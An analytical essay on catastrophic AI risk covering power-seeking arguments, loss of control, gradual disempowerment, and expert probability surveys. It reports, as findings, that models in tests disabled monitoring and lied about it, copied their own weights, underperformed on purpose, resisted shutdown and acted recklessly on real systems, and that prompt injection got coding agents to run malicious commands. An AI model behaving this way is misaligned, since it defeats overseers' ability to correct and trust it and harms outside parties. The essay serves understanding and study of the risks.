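Hendrycks and colleagues compare possible accidents at AI companies to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A catastrophic AI accident might begin when a developer overlooks a dangerous flaw, or when its managers suppress a warning about one. The developer would then release the model, or thieves would steal it. Users would put the model in charge of something important, it would fail, and the failure would spread before anyone could stop it.

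Competition makes the early steps more likely, and outsiders can do little to check on developers. The United Nations panel points out that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the data developers choose to share. Medicines and aircraft, by contrast, must pass independent assessment.

Military competition could also lead commanders to automate decisions because humans make them too slowly. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American warships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that had lost radio contact. Its captain and political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. If armed forces let AI systems respond to each other's moves within seconds, nobody would have time to refuse as Arkhipov did.

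Most industrial accidents stay fairly local, so the least certain step is whether one failure would spread to the whole world. Chernobyl sent radioactive fallout across Europe but didn't endanger civilisation. An AI accident might spread further because many organisations rely on the same few models. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents sharing a model may fail in the same way, though they have found little evidence of this in practice. Some shared weaknesses are already known. Attackers who hid instructions in material that widely used coding agents read got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Of the possible accidents, an accidental nuclear war would need the fewest further assumptions, because the weapons already exist.

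### AI systems that escape correction

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a scenario in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. This would require systems that can undermine control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and are in a setting that gives them the opportunity.

An AI system can develop harmful tendencies even if its developers mean no harm and the system is not conscious. Developers train many systems by rewarding certain behaviour, but the reward often doesn't fully match what they want. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes a system rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game. It steered in circles to keep collecting points instead of trying to win. A system can also learn the wrong lesson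 from a sound reward. Researchers trained one agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Such conflicts between a system's behaviour and people's intentions are called "misalignment".

Laboratory tests have found early forms of capabilities that could help AI evade human control. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. In one study, researchers presented files as a model's own code and parameters, and the model copied them to new servers. Other models scored worse on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Researchers designed these situations to bring out bad behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary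 use. Good behaviour in tests is also less reassuring than it was, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, partly because they couldn't work alone for long enough. At the time, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. The leading systems can now often finish a day's work, so this limit is less reassuring. To cause a loss of control, they would still have to evade monitoring, carry out long plans and survive attempts to shut them down, all in the real world and against human opposition.

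People decide how much opportunity an AI system has to cause harm. An agent that can rent computers, move money and change software could do far more damage than a chatbot that answers customers' questions. The most disputed part of the argument is whether AI systems would tend to cause harm, and in particular whether misaligned systems would try to take power from people.

### The argument from power-seeking

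The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a leading version of the argument that they would. Thorstad sets it out as six claims about the world by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
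5. This problem will grow until humanity has lost power altogether.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The first two claims have become easier to accept now that companies sell AI agents and compete to improve them. The third and fourth depend heavily on "instrumental convergence", the idea that some intermediate goals help achieve almost any final goal. For example, a system designed to prove theorems could prove more of them if it had money for computers, and none if someone switched it off. Bales and colleagues describe three ways such a system might gain power. It might have abilities far beyond those of any human, many cheap copies of it might work together, or people might willingly give it power because it was useful.

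Thorstad objects that a system may find power useful without seeking enough of it to disempower humanity, even if it is misaligned. For example, a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would hardly threaten humanity. Thorstad adds that many standard examples of misaligned goals come from very simple systems, and expects gross errors to be rarer in systems with much broader training.

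Some researchers have tried to support the argument with mathematics. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who define the power that an agent has in a situation *s* as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the agent's reward for being in the situation now, and V(s) is the most total reward it could collect from there. E is the average over the rewards the agent might value, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An agent therefore has more power when it is better placed to achieve whatever goals it may have.

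Turner and colleagues prove that, for most possible sets of rewards, keeping more options open gives an agent at least as much power as keeping fewer. Shutdown leaves only one option. Suppose an agent can either shut down or reach one of three other final states. If we assign different values to the four outcomes at random, shutdown will be the best only a quarter of the time. Turner and colleagues infer that agents will tend to avoid being switched off, and conjecture that they will also tend to gather resources at others' expense.

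Thorstad replies that the same counting can lead to implausible conclusions. Developers could add a "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. Dreamland contains so many options that most sets of rewards would favour going there and staying. If nobody would expect an intelligent agent to do that, counting possible goals is a poor guide to behaviour. Training also doesn't pick goals at random. Most people are unlikely to harm an old lady, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her across the road.

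Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may predict little, because we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The idea is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which are the agents that matter most for catastrophe.

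This is part of the best reply to Thorstad. Another part is that Carlsmith's fourth claim requires only some systems to seek power, whereas Thorstad asks for evidence about a wide range of them. If companies run millions of copies of many different systems, a rare failure in a powerful system could be enough. And a model that can explain why an act is wrong may still carry it out. The United Nations panel reports that models in laboratories have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These points make catastrophic power-seeking a serious possibility, but they don't show that we should expect it by default, so Thorstad's criticism stands on that question.

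### Break-ins during tests

In 2026 several companies found that their models had broken into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic described four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they did. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

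These incidents fit the accident route best, because people made a mistake, a capable system acted on it, and outsiders suffered an unintended intrusion. They also show that a model may continue a task despite evidence that it should stop, even outside the laboratory. But the models were doing roughly what the testers had asked, in the wrong place, rather than gathering power for their own purposes, and no mass harm followed. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the incidents without knowing how many similar tests went as planned.

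### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is caused by one overwhelming event, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or a sudden takeover. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms build up and make one another worse. A society might be able to withstand manipulation, insecure software, intrusive surveillance and economic disruption separately, but together they could weaken it until it collapsed after a shock it would once have survived.

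After a long blackout, a country with trusted officials and skilled engineers would probably restore both power and order. The same blackout could kill many more people if citizens had learned to ignore official advice after years of fake messages, and if power companies had let their staff forget how to run the grid by hand. Investigators might still blame the blackout alone, so accumulative catastrophes are easy to misclassify. Testing one model at a time is also unlikely to reveal the combined effect of thousands of ordinary AI products.

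The least certain part of this account is whether the harms would accumulate, because societies repair damage. People learn to recognise scams, companies fix software and governments change laws. Collapse becomes likely only if new harms keep arriving faster than people can deal with the old ones.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow route to catastrophe that requires no malicious user, sudden leap in capability or plot by AI systems. It gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting companies, and the systems need human work and thought to function. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter even more than deliberate steering. It is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

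In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. Companies produce what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because employers need their work. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of their influence as workers and customers. Companies that insisted on human decisions might lose to faster rivals. Total output could keep growing while a growing share of it went to things AI-run businesses needed, such as computing equipment. The shift could begin early, because people have less reason to learn skills they expect machines to take over.

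Ideas and customs have spread only when people adopted them and passed them on. Many harmful ones survived, but a belief that destroyed the community holding it usually disappeared too. AI systems can now write, select and spread material themselves, so such a belief could keep spreading after the people who held it were gone. AI systems could also try out new versions of an idea faster than people learn to resist the harmful ones.

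Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered later models' training data. A model from another company would readily imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it may be an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because AI models can easily reproduce it.

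States have needed people as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials. The need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers gave rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to states funded by oil revenue, whose rulers have less need to tax their citizens or listen to them. If AI systems also did the work of police, soldiers and clerks, the government would have less to fear from strikes, mutinies and protests.

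Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not keep one another in check. Voters could tax AI companies and use the money to support people who had lost their jobs, but companies can also use their profits to shape laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and then use the new laws to make more profit. AI companies already have a reason to oppose some regulation, and governments have a reason to develop AI quickly because they compete with other governments.

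A remedy for one problem can also make another worse. If the state paid everyone an income from taxes on AI, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on the state for money and the state would no longer need their taxes. A government that protected its citizens from manipulative AI content would gain more power over what they could see and read.

In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say in where their societies are going. Kulveit and colleagues regard even this as an enormous loss of human potential. In the worse one, people can't compete with AI-run businesses for land, energy and other necessities, or they live under a state that treats them as a nuisance. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

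### Could ownership, voting and law keep people in charge?

The natural objection is that people don't have to work to have rights. Shareholders are entitled to a company's profits whether humans or machines do the work. Retired people own property, vote and draw pensions. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth. If people owned the AI systems and kept their votes, they could make the systems serve them, and a richer society could afford to be generous.

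These examples are less reassuring than they seem, because no country has yet protected the rights of a population whose labour it could do without. Retired people live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to retire themselves. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still relies on its citizens' work and taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership, elections and courts might survive, but expect them to give people less control. AI systems might make too many decisions, too quickly, for owners to follow. Politicians might rely on AI to recommend laws, write them and explain them. Citizens would still vote, but on choices that they and their representatives understood less and less.

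This danger is plausible but not inevitable. Shareholders can't follow every decision of a human manager either, yet they can dismiss one who performs badly. The weakest step in the argument is the one from less dependence on people to a permanent loss of control. The erosion would have to continue for a long time in the most powerful countries, without an effective response, until nobody could reverse it, even though a slow process gives people time to notice and react.

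Competition is the best reason to doubt that people would react in time to gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI takes over their roles. A government can require every company in its territory to keep humans in certain roles, but it can't impose the same rule on a rival state. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this process. Making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, because the designers would face the same competitive pressures.

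They suggest measuring how far the process has gone, using indicators such as AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much popular content people still create. These figures could also help test the theory, which would look much weaker if AI did a growing share of the work for many years and governments remained just as responsive to their citizens.

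### Can a catastrophe happen without an event?

Researchers differ in how they treat gradual routes to catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control fades. Their chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind. RAND's 2024 assessment was broader and included gradual processes that might lead to collapse. Gradual disempowerment counts as a global catastrophic risk if such risks can come from processes as well as events.

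At least in its milder form, it would not meet most of the thresholds. Nobody would have to die, and the economy might be growing, so a count of deaths or dollars of damage would show nothing wrong. American laws written to address incidents would not cover it either. The idea of existential catastrophe fits better, because Ord dates such a catastrophe to the point of no return, even if that moment is peaceful.

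But people might pass that point without knowing it. Governments can agree that a nuclear explosion over a city is a disaster. To agree that people had lost too much control to AI, they would first have to decide how much human control is enough. Some citizens would gladly leave more decisions to machines, while others would see that as the loss they wanted to prevent. Until governments settle on a standard and a way to measure it, they can list gradual disempowerment as a catastrophic risk but will have no clear signal for when to act.

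## How likely is an AI catastrophe, and what do the estimates measure?

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 range from more than one in five to one in 10,000. The high figure comes from a late-2025 survey of AI risk specialists, and the low one from a 2022 forecasting tournament among people with a record of accuracy. The two groups answered different questions. In the survey, a catastrophe meant 1 million deaths or $100 billion of losses, while in the tournament it meant the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

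### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This helps them clear up misunderstandings without deferring to whoever has the most status. The three rounds ran monthly from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Most worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine worked at companies that build the most advanced AI. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis.

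The experts considered 24 risks, ranging from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. They rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

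The survey defined harm as catastrophic if it exceeded 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, or if it did comparable damage to something without a price. The MIT team's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy as examples of such damage. Experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make reasonable, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

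Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe by 2030 was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five that the experts rated most severe overall:

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
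| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapon design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or a misaligned system. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%. Technical safeguards would do little about some of these. One expert wrote that inequality is deeply entrenched, and another wrote that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Misalignment, which developers can work on directly, fell from about 17% to 9%.

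The experts also rated AI users and the affected public as the most vulnerable to the risks, but gave most of the responsibility for dealing with them to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged information, finance and national security to be the most exposed sectors.

In a separate question, every expert could pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence, ranked 8th as a concern but only 20th by severity. This may be partly because all the experts answered the question about concerns, while only those with relevant knowledge rated severity. The severity scale may also contribute, because none of its ten areas of harm, which include deaths, financial loss and privacy, measures damage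 to a person's independence or relationships.

The scale had no column for harm to AI systems themselves, so Saeri and colleagues told experts to adapt the human rights column when rating AI welfare. Many found this difficult, so the team left the ratings out of the main figures and warned against reading the low scores as a judgement that the subject is unimportant. One expert was more than 99.999% sure there was nothing to worry about, but thought the suffering, if it occurred, might far exceed that of all factory farming.

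### How the scale affects the answers

The financial threshold for a catastrophe, $100 billion, is low. It is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, and Hurricane Katrina did more damage in 2005. Yet the scale describes losses at this level as "economic collapse", so one expert may have imagined a costly disaster and another a worldwide depression. Saeri and colleagues accept that the different harms may not be equivalent, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths rather than 1 million.

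The scale also doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, as the American state laws do. One expert wrote that even with mitigations it would be hard to keep the cost of discrimination by AI below $20 billion a year. Five years at that rate would add up to $100 billion, which would count as catastrophic on the scale.

Asking people to divide 100 points among five boxes may push the estimates up. An expert with no idea what to expect might put 20 points in each, which would count as a 20% chance of catastrophe. This could help explain why the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, even with mitigations.

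The choice of average also affects the estimates. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the 2022 tournament reported medians. The mean and median can differ greatly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

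### Why nobody can add up the 24 risks

Eighteen risks of at least 10% each would add up to at least 180%, which is impossible for a probability. A more careful reader might treat the risks as independent and work out the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe:

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

But the risks aren't independent. The same deaths could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, a problem RAND's list of hazards shares. Competitive dynamics cause harm mostly by making other failures more likely. The categories also have common causes, so if one risk led to catastrophe, the others would probably have been high too. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) therefore advises against combining the figures.

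Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the panel for the chance of at least one catastrophe. If all the panel's averages are right, that chance is at least 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. It could be close to 21.5% if the risks overlap almost completely, or much higher if they don't.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years, and 80 experts on the various threats, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. Participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams, initially with only superforecasters or only experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they typically spent dozens of hours on the task.

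Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains the definitions in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. A catastrophe meant the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, or about 800 million people. Extinction was a separate question, and also covered any fall in the population to below 5,000. An EA Forum post that the institute helped write gives these median forecasts:

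| Event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Biological catastrophe | Superforecasters | – | – | 1.8% |

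The biological figure adds 1% for natural pathogens to 0.8% for engineered ones. It comes from a survey held after the tournament because the funders worried that open discussion might spread dangerous information. Specialists were generally more pessimistic than superforecasters. The gap in percentage points was widest for AI and narrowest for nuclear war, where specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.55% and superforecasters at 0.074%.

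Even within one group, the ranking of hazards depended on how catastrophe was defined. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Ord's 2020 estimate of a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century is one author's judgement and covers more than extinction.

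### Why discussion changed few minds

The institute offered prizes for persuasive arguments, yet four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants tended to look for evidence that confirmed their views, because decades would pass before a wrong forecast could embarrass anyone. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

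Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one complained of waiting more than a week for replies in a team of mostly anonymous users. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so the experts who took part may have been more worried about AI than experts in general.

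The institute also tried to reward accuracy on questions about the years after 2030, before the outcomes could be known. It asked participants to predict what others would say and paid more to those who came closest. Superforecasters did better at this, and the most successful participants in both groups tended to give lower estimates of risk. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, perhaps because they knew their own small community well.

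The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' lower risk estimates, since slow progress was one of their arguments for low risk. But across all 38 questions, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so the results don't show that the pessimists were right either.

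In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

### How much of the gap comes from the threshold?

The tournament's forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 0.01% and 0.35%, are far below the 21.5% that the Delphi panel gave for dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues attribute the difference to their more lenient definition of catastrophe, which requires 1 million deaths instead of 800 million. The threshold matters a great deal, but the choice of experts and the progress of AI since 2022 may also matter.

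The best evidence on how the threshold affects estimates comes from asking the same people about two levels of harm. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 round of the Forecasting Research Institute's three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the estimate was 1% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 5% if it progressed rapidly. Raising the threshold therefore cut the estimate by a factor of 12 to 62.

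Superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance, slightly more than the experts did. The two groups may disagree more about how far the damage from AI would spread than about whether AI will do serious damage.

Estimates from forecasting groups show a similar pattern, although the people and periods differ. At one point, Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* showed a median of 25% for at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. A separate Metaculus question about 100 deaths or $1 billion had a median of 75%. Samotsvety (2024), a team of experienced forecasters, gave a combined estimate of 9.7% for AI, and individual answers ranged from 1% to 40%. One member thought that superintelligence had a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. The same member put the chance of a million deaths due to AI, including deaths in AI-powered wars, at 70% with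 superintelligence and 20% without:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%

| Forecast | Minimum harm | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 100 deaths or $1 billion | Before 2032 | 75% |
| Metaculus | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | Before 2032 | 25% |
| Saeri and colleagues, highest single risk | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or equivalent | By 2030 | 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, rapid progress | A tenth of humanity | By 2030 | 1% |
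| 2022 tournament, AI specialists | A tenth of humanity | By 2030 | 0.35% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, slow progress | A tenth of humanity | By 2030 | 0.08% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | A tenth of humanity | By 2030 | 0.01% |

The Delphi panel and the tournament's AI specialists could both be right. Their figures differ by a factor of about 60, so they would be consistent if one in 60 of the catastrophes the Delphi panel had in mind killed a tenth of humanity. This is plausible, because disasters that large have been far rarer in history than smaller ones, and because some of the Delphi catastrophes would be financial or political and might kill nobody.

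### The experts chosen, and progress since 2022

AI specialists and superforecasters in the tournament used the same definition, so the threshold can't explain why they disagreed. The specialists' estimate for 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters'. A researcher can greatly change the result by choosing whom to ask. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and that experts may be most worried about their own subjects. They chose specialists anyway because few general forecasters know enough to compare 24 technical risks.

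Selection can have a strong effect when a group is even more self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who attended a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50% on a question adapted from one that AI researchers had answered with 5%. Selection explains only part of the gap, because the wording and date also differed.

The effect of AI progress on the forecasts is harder to isolate. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a later survey, superforecasters who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% raised it to 1% when asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. This suggests faster progress would have raised their estimates, but not to the specialists' level.

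The 2026 survey also makes it unlikely that progress since the tournament accounts for most of the gap. In its rapid-progress scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, experts gave a 1% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, about a twentieth of the highest Delphi figure. Their estimate for 2100 was 10%, close to the 12% that AI specialists had given in 2022.

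### Can the numbers guide policy?

Anyone can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rains on days with a forecast of 30%. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe can't be checked this way because nothing comparable has happened. If 2030 passes without one, the experts who gave a 21.5% chance may still have been right. The intervals in the Delphi results show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the whole panel might be from the truth.

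Small changes of wording can also change estimates greatly. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, estimated the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Wording probably affects experts less, but it still affects them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a survey in which AI researchers' median dates for two similar milestones, AI that could do most human jobs and the full automation of labour, differed by more than 69 years.

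Personal estimates are even harder to use when they leave out the period they cover or the conditions they assume. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two researchers who gave high probabilities of human extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

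Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk management systems would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable and require action. Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, made the same argument by comparing AI with nuclear power and aviation. The comparison fairly describes how societies treat danger, but these estimates don't fully support it. Engineers can estimate the chance that a reactor or an aircraft will fail from tests and past accidents, and they don't normally count a large financial loss as equivalent to a million deaths.

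Policy doesn't always need a precise probability, though. The superforecasters' estimate for this century, a 2.13% chance of losing 800 million people, means an expected toll of about 17 million. The specialists' 12% would mean 96 million. Either would justify serious spending on measures that work, even if the real risk were several times smaller. But no estimate of the danger can show which measures work. Saeri and colleagues asked what might go wrong and who should deal with it, not how well any remedy would perform. They also described the pragmatic mitigations so briefly that experts may have imagined different policies.

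People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe can still agree on where extra resources should go. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. By the end of the tournament, superforecasters gave nuclear war the largest share when dividing $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on any of the risks. They may have thought AI was a smaller danger than nuclear war but more neglected.

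RAND's researchers refused to rank AI against other hazards by probability, and the spread of these estimates supports that decision. Narrower forecasts tied to observable events are more useful. In another study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI models reached certain test results. The absolute figures may be wrong, but a government can watch for those results and prepare its response before models reach them.

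## How does the framing handle the economic future?

Framing AI as a catastrophic risk lets economists ask how much danger a richer future would be worth, and economics offers ways to make companies pay for the risks they create. The framing is much less suited to asking who gets the income, because dollar thresholds for catastrophe measure total losses, and a country's output could rise while most of its people became poorer.

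### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long people should go on using an AI that raises consumption per person by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. Jones chose the growth rate to be generous to AI and says that the risk figures are "completely made up", but the model is useful for showing what the answer depends on.

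Jones first puts lives and money in the same unit. Standard American valuations make a year of life worth about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Jones calls this ratio v. Another year of AI brings a gain of g and an expected loss of δ × v. At the start the gain is 0.10 and the loss is 0.01 × 6 = 0.06, so people should continue. As they get richer, though, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. They should stop when the loss equals the gain:

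v = g/δ = 10

The time this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. When γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. This is logarithmic utility, and it gives v = 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. For v to reach 10, ln(c) has to reach 4, so consumption has to grow about 55-fold. At 10% a year that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

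When γ = 2, the ratio is v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after consumption has risen by only 57%. People should stop after about 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. They stop so early because well-being now has a ceiling of 7 in the model's units, however rich people become. It is already 6 today, so they would be risking 6 to gain at most 1.

| γ | Years of AI growth | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
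|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, g/δ would be 5, which is below 6, and people should stop at once whatever the value of γ. But the AI specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, or only about 0.04% a year. At that rate, with γ = 2, the same formula would allow about 36 years of AI growth at a total risk of about 1.4%. The model therefore can't settle the argument between people who disagree about the danger.

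Jones points out that rich and poor people should also answer differently. With γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, as before, someone who consumes half the American average should accept about 11 years of AI growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should want to stop immediately. This assumes that the poorer person's income would grow as fast as everyone else's, which is one of the main uncertainties about an economy run by AI.

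### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, people face a single risk of extinction, when they adopt the AI, and Jones calculates how large that risk could be before they should refuse. The model also includes growth of 2% a year without AI and the possibility that AI medicine cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

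| γ | Highest acceptable risk: 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With γ = 2, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1%, whereas longer lives combined with fast growth would justify 29%. This is because wealth can raise well-being only up to a limit, while an extra year of life is worth about as much as the year before it. Someone who cared equally about every year of life would accept up to a 50% risk of death now in return for a doubled lifespan, since the expected number of years would be the same. People in the model care somewhat less about distant years, so they would accept a smaller risk.

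Ordinary growth also lowers the acceptable risk, because people who refuse the AI still get richer. With γ = 2 and no medical gains, the acceptable risk is 4.9%, but it would be about 12% if the economy would never grow again without the AI.

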